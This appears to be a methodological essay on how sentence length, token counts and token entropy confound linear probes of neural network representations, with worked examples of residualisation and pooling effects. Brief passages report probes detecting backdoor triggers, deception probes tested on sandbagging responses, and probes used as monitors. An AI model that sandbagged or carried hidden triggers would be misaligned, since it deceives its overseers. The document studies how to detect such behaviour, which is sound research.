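# Separating Concepts from Surface Confounds in Probes of Learned Representations

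## What a probe score can and cannot show

A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal state. When the probe predicts well, researchers often conclude that the network represents the property. Researchers have used probes to study grammar, truthfulness and reasoning in language models, and neuroscientists apply the same method, which they call decoding, to recordings of brain activity.

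A probe's score can mislead when the property being tested correlates with a surface property, meaning a quantity that can be computed from the text without the network. For example, complex sentences are usually longer than simple ones, so a probe that detects only length will still classify most of them correctly. Other surface properties include the count of certain tokens (the words or pieces of words in which a language model takes in text) and how varied the tokens are. Researchers mainly check for this problem by residualisation, which subtracts from a variable the part that the surface properties predict, and by comparing the direction a probe finds with the directions that encode the surface properties.

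### Representations and linear probes

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers for an input, often hundreds or thousands of them. That list is the layer's representation of the input, also called a hidden state or latent code. Call it z. To build a probe, a researcher runs a set of inputs through the network, leaves the network itself unchanged, and fits a second model that maps each z to a label, such as the grammatical category of a word. The property behind the label is the target. A linear probe has the form

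prediction = w·z + b

where w holds one weight for each coordinate of z, w·z is the sum of the coordinates times their weights, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no target, the probe's answer is yes when the result is above zero. For a graded target, the result is itself the prediction.

The score comes from held-out data, examples that played no part in the fitting. For categories it is usually accuracy. For graded targets it is usually R², the share of the target's variance that the probe accounts for:

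R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1. Guessing the mean every time gives 0, and a probe that does worse than that on held-out data gets a negative value. A low score is weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this distinction between information that is present and information that is linearly decodable.

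The prediction changes fastest when z moves along the weight vector w and does not change when z moves at right angles to it, so researchers treat w as the direction in which the network encodes the target. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) follow twelve linguistic concepts through the training of two language models. For concepts with graded targets, they scale w to length one and take it as the concept's direction. They call such directions operational definitions, which seems the right amount of caution, because the fitting procedure guarantees only that the label can be extracted using the direction.

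### From a score to a concept

The usual argument is that if a probe predicts the target on held-out data, the representation contains information about the target, and the network therefore represents the concept. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the neuroscientific version of this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false.

If a probe beats guessing on fresh data, we can infer that z contains information about the target, because if the two were statistically independent, the probe could do so only by luck. But "contains information about the target" is a much weaker statement than it sounds, as an invented example shows.

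Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents the difference between simple sentences and complex ones, which contain a subordinate clause. She collects 500 simple sentences of 5 to 12 words and 500 complex sentences of 18 to 30 words. Consider three networks whose representations have two coordinates. Complexity is 1 for a complex sentence and 0 for a simple one.

| What the representation holds | z | A probe that scores 100% | Its answer for "I know he left" |
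|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | (length, 0) | length − 15 | simple (wrong) |
| Complexity only | (0, complexity) | complexity − 0.5 | complex (right) |
| Both | (length, complexity) | either of these, or any sum of the two | depends on the weights |

Every probe in the table has perfect accuracy on held-out sentences from the same collection. Every representation also contains information about complexity, because in this collection a sentence's length determines whether it is complex. Yet the length-only network gives "I know he left" and "The dog left early" the same z. Nothing in that network corresponds to a subordinate clause, so it would be a mistake to say that it represents complexity.

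A network that encodes both length and complexity is harder to interpret, and is probably the realistic case. The score does not show whether the probe is using complexity. Common fitting procedures penalise large weights, so unless the researcher first rescales the coordinates, the probe will rely on the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, which here is length. She would then correctly conclude that the network encodes complexity but misidentify where it does so.

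Real correlations are looser than this one, but they can still produce a good score. Suppose the target is a graded measure of complexity whose correlation with length is r. The best straight-line prediction from length accounts for a share r² of the target's variance, so a representation that encodes only length reaches an R² of r². At r = 0.9 that is 0.81, which most readers would take as strong evidence that the representation encodes the concept. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), which introduced an early set of probing tasks, addressed this problem for the depth of a sentence's parse tree, the branching diagram of its grammar. Depth naturally rises with length, so the paper used sentences chosen to remove the correlation.

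Even when a concept is certainly present, it can be unclear what information a classifier uses. The primary visual cortex contains columns of cells that respond to the orientation of lines, and classifiers can tell from brain scans which orientation a person is viewing. But Ritchie and colleagues point out that the scans are too coarse to resolve those columns straightforwardly. The classifier may be using chance unevenness in how the scanner samples the columns, a bias in the cortex's map of the visual field, or activity from the edges of the stimulus. Neuroscientists had not settled which, and Ritchie and colleagues write that "we rarely know what information a classifier actually relies on".

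Information that a probe can decode may also fall short of a representation because the network may not use it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) follows philosophical accounts on which a pattern of activity represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information in its task, and the system can sometimes misrepresent the feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes decodable information from information that later computation uses. Testing for use means changing the representation and observing what the network does. This provides valuable evidence but does not by itself identify the concept, because moving z along a direction that blends length with complexity changes both at once.

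### What makes a variable a confound

Length in the example is a confound. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) counts a variable as a confound if the data encode it, it correlates with the target, and it is "not of primary interest". For a probe, "the data" means the representation. Length would not help the probe if it did not correlate with complexity or if the representation did not encode it. Representations often do encode sentence length. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) reports accuracies of 82% to 87% for predicting it from a recurrent network's sentence vectors.

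The remaining part of the definition, "not of primary interest", depends on the researcher. A classifier that distinguishes men's brains from women's may be using overall size, since men's intracranial volume is about 15% larger on average. A researcher studying local differences in anatomy would treat that size difference as a confound, while it would be a finding for someone studying brain size. As Snoek and colleagues write, "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". Similarly, a linguist studying how networks track sentence length would have to treat complexity as the confound.

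For some purposes, the distinction between a concept and a surface confound hardly matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes linear probes that detect when a hidden trigger has switched a model into harmful behaviour, with an AUROC above 99% (chance is 50%). Someone who only wants an alarm can accept whatever signal the probe detects, as long as that signal still accompanies the behaviour wherever the alarm is used. But a claim about which concept the network has learned also requires evidence that the probe is not detecting a confound.

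### Memorisation, control tasks and selectivity

Researchers worried early on that a probe could instead succeed by memorising. During training, the probe is given "walk" many times with the label "verb". If it can identify the word from z, it can store the pairing and later give the right answer without using anything the network has encoded about grammar, so the knowledge is in the probe. A probe that uses length memorises almost nothing, since its whole rule is one threshold. The information it uses is in the representation, but it is about length rather than the concept being probed.

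*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the best-known check for memorisation, using ELMo, a language model that predates current transformer designs. The control task for grammatical categories assigns each distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 category labels at random. Every occurrence of the word carries that label, whatever its role in the sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising words and storing the label for each. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

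A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small nonlinear network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The probes had almost identical scores on the real task but very different capacities to memorise. This 2019 finding helped make the case for simple probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity, arguing that the optimal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, so the task looks little like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy falls substantially when the probed model has random weights, so control accuracy reflects the representation as well as the probe.

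Selectivity does bear on one confound, word identity. Many words occur almost exclusively in one grammatical category, so a probe for category may owe its score to word identity (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Decodability*). Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), and they suggested that the first-layer probes rely more on word identity.

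A control task does not reveal a length confound. If every word given to the length-only network takes its sentence's label, simple or complex, with equally many words of each, the probe still scores 100%. The control task instead labels each word type by a coin toss. Sentence length is almost useless for predicting these labels, so control accuracy is about 50% and selectivity is about 50 points, the maximum with two balanced classes. Selectivity would be lower if the representation also encoded word identity, because the probe could then memorise some of the random labels.

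Recent work still overstates what selectivity shows. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", although they warn in the same survey that probes can exploit correlated features such as word frequency. Wang and colleagues describe selectivity as isolating "the decodability driven by the concept itself". One of their concepts is a word's depth in the parse tree, which can be greater in longer sentences, and a control task built on word types does not control for sentence length.

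### Permutation tests

A permutation test is a simpler check, in which the researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels across examples, refits the probe, and records the score. If r of R shuffles score at least as high as the real labels did, the p-value is (r + 1)/(R + 1). This tests whether the probe is flexible enough to fit anything, which is why *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) includes one alongside a high held-out R².

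Shuffling the complexity labels breaks their link to length as well as their link to z. The real score is therefore compared with scores from data in which length predicts nothing, and the length-only probe also beats those scores easily. A small p-value shows that the representation and the labels are related, but not how. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) correctly notes that its permutation analyses test dependence on the labels and not "freedom from other confounding".

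Some studies treat shuffled-label tests as evidence that a probe does not rely on spurious correlations. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that a probe for correctness in medical question answering has an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averages 0.488 with shuffled ones. It concludes that the probe is not reading "spurious structure in the hidden states", but the AUROC would also have fallen to chance if the probe had detected only a difference in length between correct and incorrect answers. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) similarly offers 200 permutations as evidence against spurious correlations. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample. Its probe for types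 of reasoning was 100% accurate and passed a permutation test with p < 0.0002, even though its labels exactly matched the source dataset of each question.

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) probes for signs that a model has seen test questions in training. Besides randomised labels, Braun requires a second control, the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences alone. Another option is to change the shuffle. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026), which compares how different networks arrange the same words, shuffles word labels only among words of equal length, so that length is as informative after the shuffle as before. The scores with unshuffled labels beat those from all 1,000 shuffles, but this was also true for an untrained network, so at least some of the agreement between networks must come from something other than length or learning.

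The restricted shuffle needs sentences of the same length with different labels, and the invented collection has none. Shuffling within each length would therefore change no labels, so every shuffled score would equal the real one and p would be 1 for all three networks, including the one that encodes only complexity. To tell the networks apart, the researcher would have to find short complex sentences and long simple ones.

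## Why representations carry length, token counts and token entropy

In the invented example, the representation encoded length by construction. Real networks encode length for several reasons, some related to the task a language model performs and others to how researchers turn a text of many tokens into a single vector. They encode token counts and token entropy for largely the same reasons.

### Three surface properties

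The length of a sequence, T, is the number of tokens in it. Length depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the same text can have different lengths for two models. Some studies measure length in words or characters instead. A token count, c_v, is the number of times token v occurs in the sequence. Researchers often sum the counts for a group of tokens, such as all punctuation marks.

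Token entropy measures how varied the tokens within one sequence are. Let p_v = c_v/T be the share of the sequence that token v takes up. Then

H = −Σ p_v log₂ p_v

where the sum runs over the distinct tokens in the sequence and the unit is the bit. In the string A A A B, the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, so

H = −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75) − (0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits

In a string of eight distinct tokens, each token makes up 1/8 of the string and contributes 1/8 × 3 bits, so the token entropy is 3 bits. A string that repeats one token has an entropy of 0, however long it is.

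With K distinct tokens, entropy is highest when all are equally frequent, where it equals log₂ K. A sequence of T tokens has at most T distinct ones, so its entropy cannot exceed log₂ T. A four-token string can have at most 2 bits, and a text with 6 bits must have at least 64 tokens. A long text can still have low entropy if it is repetitive. But longer passages of ordinary prose keep introducing new words, so length and entropy usually rise together, and controlling for one partly controls for the other.

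"Token entropy" has a second meaning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), which is about training language models to reason, applies the same formula to the probabilities a model assigns to the possible next tokens. This gives a value at each position that measures the model's uncertainty. In the string "1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8", with one token per number, all eight tokens differ, so the entropy of the token frequencies is 3 bits, the maximum for eight tokens. But a good language model will give almost all the probability to 9 as the next token, so its next-token entropy is close to 0. Only the first kind is a surface property, because computing the second requires the network.

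In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on molecules written as strings encoded length, token counts and token entropy at once.

### Position

A text's length is the position of its last token, so a representation taken at the last token carries length if it carries position. Transformers, the design behind current language models, need position information to distinguish word orders. Some add a learned position vector to each token's own vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that in one such model, several attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, write position a second time in directions of their own. Position accounts for 90% to 99% of the variance in what these heads write. Removing this copy while keeping the original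 position vectors raised the model's prediction loss 38 times as much as control removals did, so later computation evidently uses the second copy.

Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which make the raw attention score between two tokens depend on position only through the distance between them. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces two routes by which these models still get information about absolute position, such as whether a token is at position 50 or position 100.

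Each token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and this rule reveals position in two ways. First, attention weights add up to 1, so if the token at position i attended equally to all i tokens available to it, each would receive 1/i, and the weight on the first token would reveal i. Second, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector develops in the same way in every text that begins with that token, and later tokens can use it as a fixed reference. This position signal is strongest at the beginning of a text. It falls by a factor of about four after the first five tokens and is small beyond 25, so it better explains how a network distinguishes 5 tokens from 15 than 500 from 600.

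### Counting and stopping

Some tasks require a model to keep count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires comparing the number of characters in the current line with the width. A linear probe on the representation after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. However, the average representations for counts from 1 to 150 form a curve that twists through about six dimensions, and substituting the average for a different count changes where the model breaks the line. A probe direction gives only a straight-line summary of that curve, so even an R² near 1 does not mean that a single direction holds all the information about length.

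A model that writes text also has to stop at some point. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models summarise sentences and trained a small nonlinear network to predict how many tokens the model had written so far. Using the output of the second attention layer, the network reached an R² of 0.95 to 0.99 on Llama-2-7B, depending on the prompt. In a larger model of the same family, multiplying a few units by a constant made the summaries longer or shorter.

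Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (*How Much is Left?*, 2026) tested whether the representation also shows how much of an answer is still to come. They studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B) on seven datasets. In two datasets, the model counts up or down, so the prompt fixes the length of the answer. The other five contain natural-language questions, from trivia to competition mathematics. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the length of the whole answer from the representation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The baseline always predicts the median length.

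On the natural-language datasets, the probe's average error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times the baseline's. For Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe's average error was 42.3 tokens and the baseline's was 58.7. No probe could bring the error close to zero, because the model samples its answers at random, so the same question gets answers of different lengths. When Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, the length of an answer differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average.

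Part of the probe's success may also come from surface features of the question, since long questions may call for long answers. To check, Merzouk and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, using only the question's length and weighted word frequencies. Its error was 50.5 tokens, and it achieved half of the probe's improvement over the baseline. The other half seems to come from something these statistics miss, although the comparison covers only one model and one dataset, and a more flexible model of the text might close more of the gap.

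A second probe predicts the remaining length at every position of the answer. In Qwen3-4B, another open model, its prediction rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at the word "Wait", which often begins a self-correction, and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions without the word. Merzouk and colleagues point out that their comparison cannot separate two explanations for the rise. The model's estimate of the remaining work may have increased, or the probe may have learned to add tokens whenever it detects "Wait", since the word also tends to come before long remainders in the training data. In the second case, the identity of the token would be a confound for a probe whose target is length.

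They also tried steering, which means moving the representation along the probe direction while the model writes. At layer 24 of Llama, on GSM8K, this changed the typical answer length to between 0.65 and 1.21 times normal, depending on which way and how far they moved it. This is decent evidence that the probe direction can influence length, but weaker evidence that it is special, because they did not try random directions and they chose the layer and the range after testing three layers. At layer 8, a push meant to lengthen the answers shortened them.

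These results matter for probes with different targets. For example, a probe for question difficulty, read at the end of the prompt, could be detecting how long the answer will be. Controlling for prompt length would not rule that out.

### How averaging brings in length

Length can also enter without any counting by the network. To get one vector for a whole text, researchers often average the vectors of its tokens, which they call mean pooling. Write h₁ to h_T for the token vectors and z for their average:

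z = (h₁ + … + h_T)/T

Suppose the token vectors are independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ (no longer the sign for a sum). The expected value of z is then μ, whatever the length. But the expected squared norm of a random vector is the squared norm of its mean plus the variances of all its coordinates. Averaging T independent draws divides each variance by T. The variances of a single token's coordinates add up to the trace of the covariance matrix, tr(Σ), so

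E‖z‖² = ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/T

The pooled vectors of longer texts therefore have smaller norms and lie closer to μ. The variance still shrinks with length in real texts, but more slowly, because their tokens are not independent.

Whether a linear probe can use this depends on a detail of preparation. Under these assumptions, the expected value of w·z is w·μ at every length, so a linear probe cannot read length from the raw averages. A nonlinear probe can, because it can compute the norm. So can a linear probe if the researcher first scales every pooled vector to length one. The component of the scaled vector along the direction of μ is then roughly ‖μ‖/√(‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/T), which grows with T. An example with ‖μ‖² = 100 and tr(Σ) = 400 gives these values:

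| Tokens in the text | Expected squared norm | Component along μ after scaling | Cosine between two unrelated texts of this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 125 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 104 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

An early study, *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, unexpectedly found that plain averages of word vectors encode sentence length. A classifier given these averages assigned sentences to one of eight length ranges with 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common range. Accuracy dropped only slightly when random words replaced the real ones, so words typical of long sentences were not the main cause. The norm of the average fell as sentences grew longer, as the formula predicts. Two years later, *What you can cram into a single vector* included sentence length among its standard probing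 tasks.

Averaging also preserves information about token counts. If each token in the vocabulary had its own coordinate, the average would be the list of shares p_v. Token entropy is a nonlinear function of these shares, so the average would determine it too. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes a similar construction in which an attention head that attends equally to every token outputs a histogram of the tokens. Representations usually have far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens, so their average preserves the histogram only approximately.

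### Length in cosine similarity

Researchers often compare pooled vectors by their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive its approximate expected value for two unrelated texts of m and n tokens:

E[cos] ≈ 1 / (√(1 + ρ/m) × √(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = tr(Σ)/‖μ‖²

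The last column of the table uses this formula with ρ = 4. The cosine rises with both lengths because longer texts lie closer to the shared mean, even if they have nothing else in common.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, isolated the effect by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With mean-pooled vectors from the language model DeBERTa-v3, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, so its distance from 1 shrank by a factor of three. The formula would predict a factor of about 14 for independent tokens. The distance probably shrank less because the words of one comment share a topic, so their deviations from the mean do not cancel out.

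A common remedy is to subtract the average vector of the whole collection before computing the cosine. In Liu and Shu's data, the cosine still depended on length after this subtraction, but in a different way, falling from 0.337 at 10 words to 0.026 at 40 and then rising to 0.321 at 150. The choice of model mattered more. One model trained to compare sentences showed almost no trend even without the subtraction, but another model of the same kind showed a larger rise than DeBERTa.

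Such effects can produce what looks like a finding about concepts. Some researchers had concluded from cosine similarities that language models for code represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Mitra and Kumar took 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and measured how much closer each of the other three languages was to Python than to the remaining two. In CodeLlama-7B, the ratio of the shortest to the longest solution, in tokens, accounted for 72% of the variance in this measure across problems. In three other code models, it accounted for 52% to 75%.

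They then replaced the cosine with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of token vectors instead of two averages. Let X and Y have one row per token, with matching tokens in the same row. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is equivalent to listing the inner products between all pairs of tokens in X, doing the same for Y, and taking the cosine between the two lists. CKA is high when tokens that resemble each other in one program also do so in the other. Since it averages no token vectors, the term tr(Σ)/T does not arise. With CKA, the share of variance that length and two further predictors explained together fell to 13%, and the relationship with length changed sign.

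That is a large change, but pooling was not the only difference. The matched rows contained only tokens that appear in both programs, so CKA also compared less of the content. Mitra and Kumar attribute Python's apparent closeness to its short token sequences, but this seems inconsistent with their formula, in which a shorter sequence lowers the cosine. The result shows that the cosine measure depends heavily on length, but it does not establish why Python looked central.

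Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, found a similar dependence on length when they compared code with English descriptions of the same kind of problem. The average solution length ranged from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. Across 11 programming languages, the rank correlation between a language's average length and its similarity to English reached 0.96 in the most affected layer of Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.88 in CodeLlama. In StarEncoder, a smaller model of a different design, it never exceeded 0.23. The correlations with length were weaker for comparisons between programming languages, between 0.24 and 0.49.

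Length probably does not fully explain the result here either. Diera and colleagues repeated the comparison using only solutions of 200 to 800 characters and subtracting the mean vector. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were still closest to English in all three models, although average solution length continued to differ between languages by a factor of up to 1.6.

### Which tokens to average

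The choice of tokens can reverse a probe's verdict. In an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a researcher trained linear probes for deception on 287 role-play responses and tested them on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions. Some of these responses were honest, and others were sandbagging, meaning that they deliberately underperformed. One probe used the average over the whole response and the other used the average over its last four tokens. The researcher then replaced each response with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen answer, and scored the same probes again. The scores are AUROC values, the chance that a random deceptive response ranks above a random honest one:

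| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

On the original responses, the probe that averaged over the whole response usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones, while the probe that averaged over the last four tokens did slightly better than chance. Using the fixed sentence raised the whole-response probe's score by 0.207 and lowered the four-token probe's score by 0.192, so the two ways of averaging lead to opposite conclusions about whether the original format helped or hurt the probe. Because the fixed sentence changed the length and format and also removed the reasoning, the experiment doesn't show which of these changes the probes were responding to.

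## Removing the confound from the target

Suppose the sentences in the invented example have graded complexity scores that correlate with length at 0.8. A probe of a network that encodes only length would then reach an R² of 0.64. To find out whether a probe detects anything beyond length, the researcher can subtract the part of each score that length predicts and probe for the remainder, called the residualised target.

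### The procedure

Let C be the confound panel, a table with one row per text and one column per confound. The researcher then takes these steps:

1. Divide the texts into training rows and held-out rows.
2. On the training rows, fit a predictor g of the target y from C. This is usually a linear regression.
3. For every row, compute y_res = y − g(C), without refitting g.
4. On the training rows, train the probe to predict y_res from the representation z.
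5. On the held-out rows, compute the R² of the probe's predictions of y_res.

Elabid and colleagues, for example, fit g by ridge regression and then run the same kind of linear probe on the residuals as on the original targets. Fitting g on the training rows alone matters because refitting it on the held-out rows would use the answers needed to score the probe. When the panel is large and there are few training rows, g overfits and removes too much from the training targets, so the probe trains on a different quantity from the one in the test.

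For the worked example, write the complexity score as

y = 0.8c + 0.6s

where c is length and s is the specific part of complexity, the part unrelated to length. A sentence has a high s if, say, its clauses are nested more deeply than is usual for its length. Let c and s be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of y is then 0.8² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

The best prediction from length is g(C) = 0.8c, which leaves y_res = 0.6s. A sentence with c = 1 and s = −0.5 has a complexity score of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Length predicts 0.8, so the residual is −0.3. The sentence is more complex than average but less complex than its length predicts.

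If the representation holds only c, the raw probe predicts 0.8c and has an R² of 0.64. Because c does not help predict 0.6s, the R² after residualisation is 0, though it may be slightly negative on held-out data.

Now suppose the representation also holds half the variance of s. Let s = (a + b)/√2, where a and b are independent with variance 1, and let z = (c, a). A probe for the raw target explains all of the 0.64 of variance that comes from length and half of the 0.36 that comes from s, so its R² is 0.82. A probe for the residualised target explains half of that target's variance, so the residual R² is 0.5.

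### What the residual R² is a share of

The scores of 0.82 and 0.5 have different denominators. The raw R² is a share of all the variance in complexity, while the residual R² is a share of the 0.36 that length does not explain. The residual probe therefore explains 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 of the total variance, which equals the gain over length alone, 0.82 − 0.64.

Call the R² of g(C) as a prediction of y the confound-only R². The general rule is

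raw R² − confound-only R² = residual R² × (1 − confound-only R²)

The rule holds if a linear probe can read the confounds from z. (Strictly, it only needs to be able to read the combination g(C).) The best linear prediction of y is then g(C) plus the best linear prediction of y_res, so the raw probe and the residual probe make the same errors. Those errors amount to a share 1 − raw R² of the variance of y. They also amount to a share 1 − residual R² of the variance of y_res, which is itself a share 1 − confound-only R² of the variance of y. Therefore

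1 − raw R² = (1 − residual R²) × (1 − confound-only R²)

and rearranging this gives the rule. It is exact for least-squares fits scored on the rows used for fitting, and approximate on held-out data. For one chemical property in the study by Elabid and colleagues, it predicts a raw R² of 0.361 + 0.639 × 0.686 = 0.799, and the measured value was 0.797.

A residual R² is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the confound-only R². If the confounds account for 95% of the target's variance, a residual R² of 0.5 is only 2.5% of the total variance.

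### Incremental R², semipartial and partial correlation

A related measure, incremental R², is the R² of a regression on the representation z and the confounds C together, minus the R² of a regression on C alone. It is the share of the target's total variance that the representation explains beyond the confounds. *Bayesian estimation of explained variance in ANOVA designs* (Marsman, Waldorp and colleagues, 2019) defines the squared semipartial correlation as this same quantity. Dividing it by the share of variance the confounds leave unexplained, 1 − confound-only R², gives the squared partial correlation, which is the share of that leftover variance that the representation explains when the regression also includes the confounds.

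A partial correlation removes the confounds from both variables before correlating them, while a semipartial correlation removes them from only one, usually the predictor. Residualising the target removes them from the outcome instead, so the residual R² measures how much of the outcome's remaining variance a probe can predict from the representation alone.

The measures can disagree when the representation does not hold length separately:

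| What z holds | Raw R² | Residual R² | Incremental R² | Squared partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c and half of s | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Half of s | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| The single number c + s | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

A representation that holds half of s and nothing about length scores higher after residualisation, because the subtraction removes a part of the target that the probe could not predict. The representation has a raw R² well below the 0.64 available from length alone, even though it contains information that length does not.

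Residualisation can understate what a representation adds. For example, a representation might consist of the single number c + s. A researcher who knows the length can subtract c and recover s exactly, so the squared partial correlation is 1. The residual probe is given only the sum, in which length acts as noise, so its R² is 0.5. If the number were 10c + s, the residual R² would be about 0.01 and the squared partial correlation would still be 1.

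*Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists as a misperception the belief that analysing residuals is equivalent to including the confound in the model. Comparing groups on residuals from a single regression over the whole sample is too conservative a test. Chen, Hribar and Melessa, in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, find that the same two-step procedure biases regression coefficients in accounting research, by an amount that depends on how strongly the predictors are correlated.

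The problem is probably smaller for probes, since representations have hundreds of coordinates and often encode length well. Researchers can easily check for it by training probes for the confounds themselves, or by adding C to the residual probe's inputs, which makes the probe's R² the squared partial correlation.

Studies of language models use several of these variants. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) regresses five variables, including reasoning length and problem difficulty, out of the probe's score rather than the target. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests whether a confidence measure taken from the first token of an answer merely tracks the answer's length. It uses a partial correlation that controls for correctness, because wrong answers tend to be longer and less confident. For Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions, this control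 shrinks the correlation between confidence and length from −0.16 to −0.02. On TriviaQA, a similar set, a correlation of about −0.18 remains, so correctness does not explain the link with length there.

### How to interpret a drop

When the confounds are linearly readable, the rule for residual R² also determines the size of the drop:

raw R² − residual R² = confound-only R² × (1 − residual R²)

In the worked example this is 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32.

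If the score drops to zero, length explains all of the raw score, so the raw score does not support the claim that the network encodes complexity. The network may still encode complexity, because a linear probe misses information in nonlinear form and the subtraction also removes any part of the concept that varies with length. If the probe cannot read length from z, a score near zero may also result from the 10c + s problem.

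A partial drop shows that the representation contains information about the target that g(C) does not capture. This could be the concept or another confound missing from the panel. Multiplying the residual R² by 1 − confound-only R² gives the share of the target's total variance that this information explains. The drop does not measure how much of the raw score could come from length. In the worked example, the score falls by 0.32, but length alone reaches 0.64.

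Some drop is normal even for a very good representation, because residualisation does not remove errors in the labels. Suppose a quarter of the 0.36 is random error in the complexity scores. A representation that captures everything except this error would have a raw R² of 0.91 and a residual R² of 0.27/0.36 = 0.75.

If the score does not drop, the confounds may barely predict the target, in which case the subtraction changed little and the test was not demanding. Alternatively, the representation may predict nearly all of the target. If z holds c and all of s, both scores are 1, even though length accounts for 64% of the variance. The stable score is then good evidence that the representation encodes s, but it does not show that the raw probe direction is free of the confound. The probe trained on the raw target has a weight of 0.8 on c and 0.6 on s, so its direction still depends more on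 length than on the specific part.

The confound-only score distinguishes the two cases. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) probes a model's representation of a programming problem to predict whether the code it goes on to write will pass its tests. The AUROC is 0.881, and it falls only to 0.842 after the removal of prompt length, in this case from the representation instead of the target. Prompt length alone reaches 0.657, so it does predict success to some extent, and most of the probe's advantage over chance does not depend on it. (The arithmetic above applies to R² and not to AUROC.)

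### What a probe adds to the model's own confidence

A confound can also be a property of the model's output. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) uses residualisation to test whether a probe can detect a language model's bad predictions better than the model's own output can. The confound is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its most likely next token. Anyone running the model can already see this number, so a probe that only recovers it from an earlier layer would be useless as an additional monitor.

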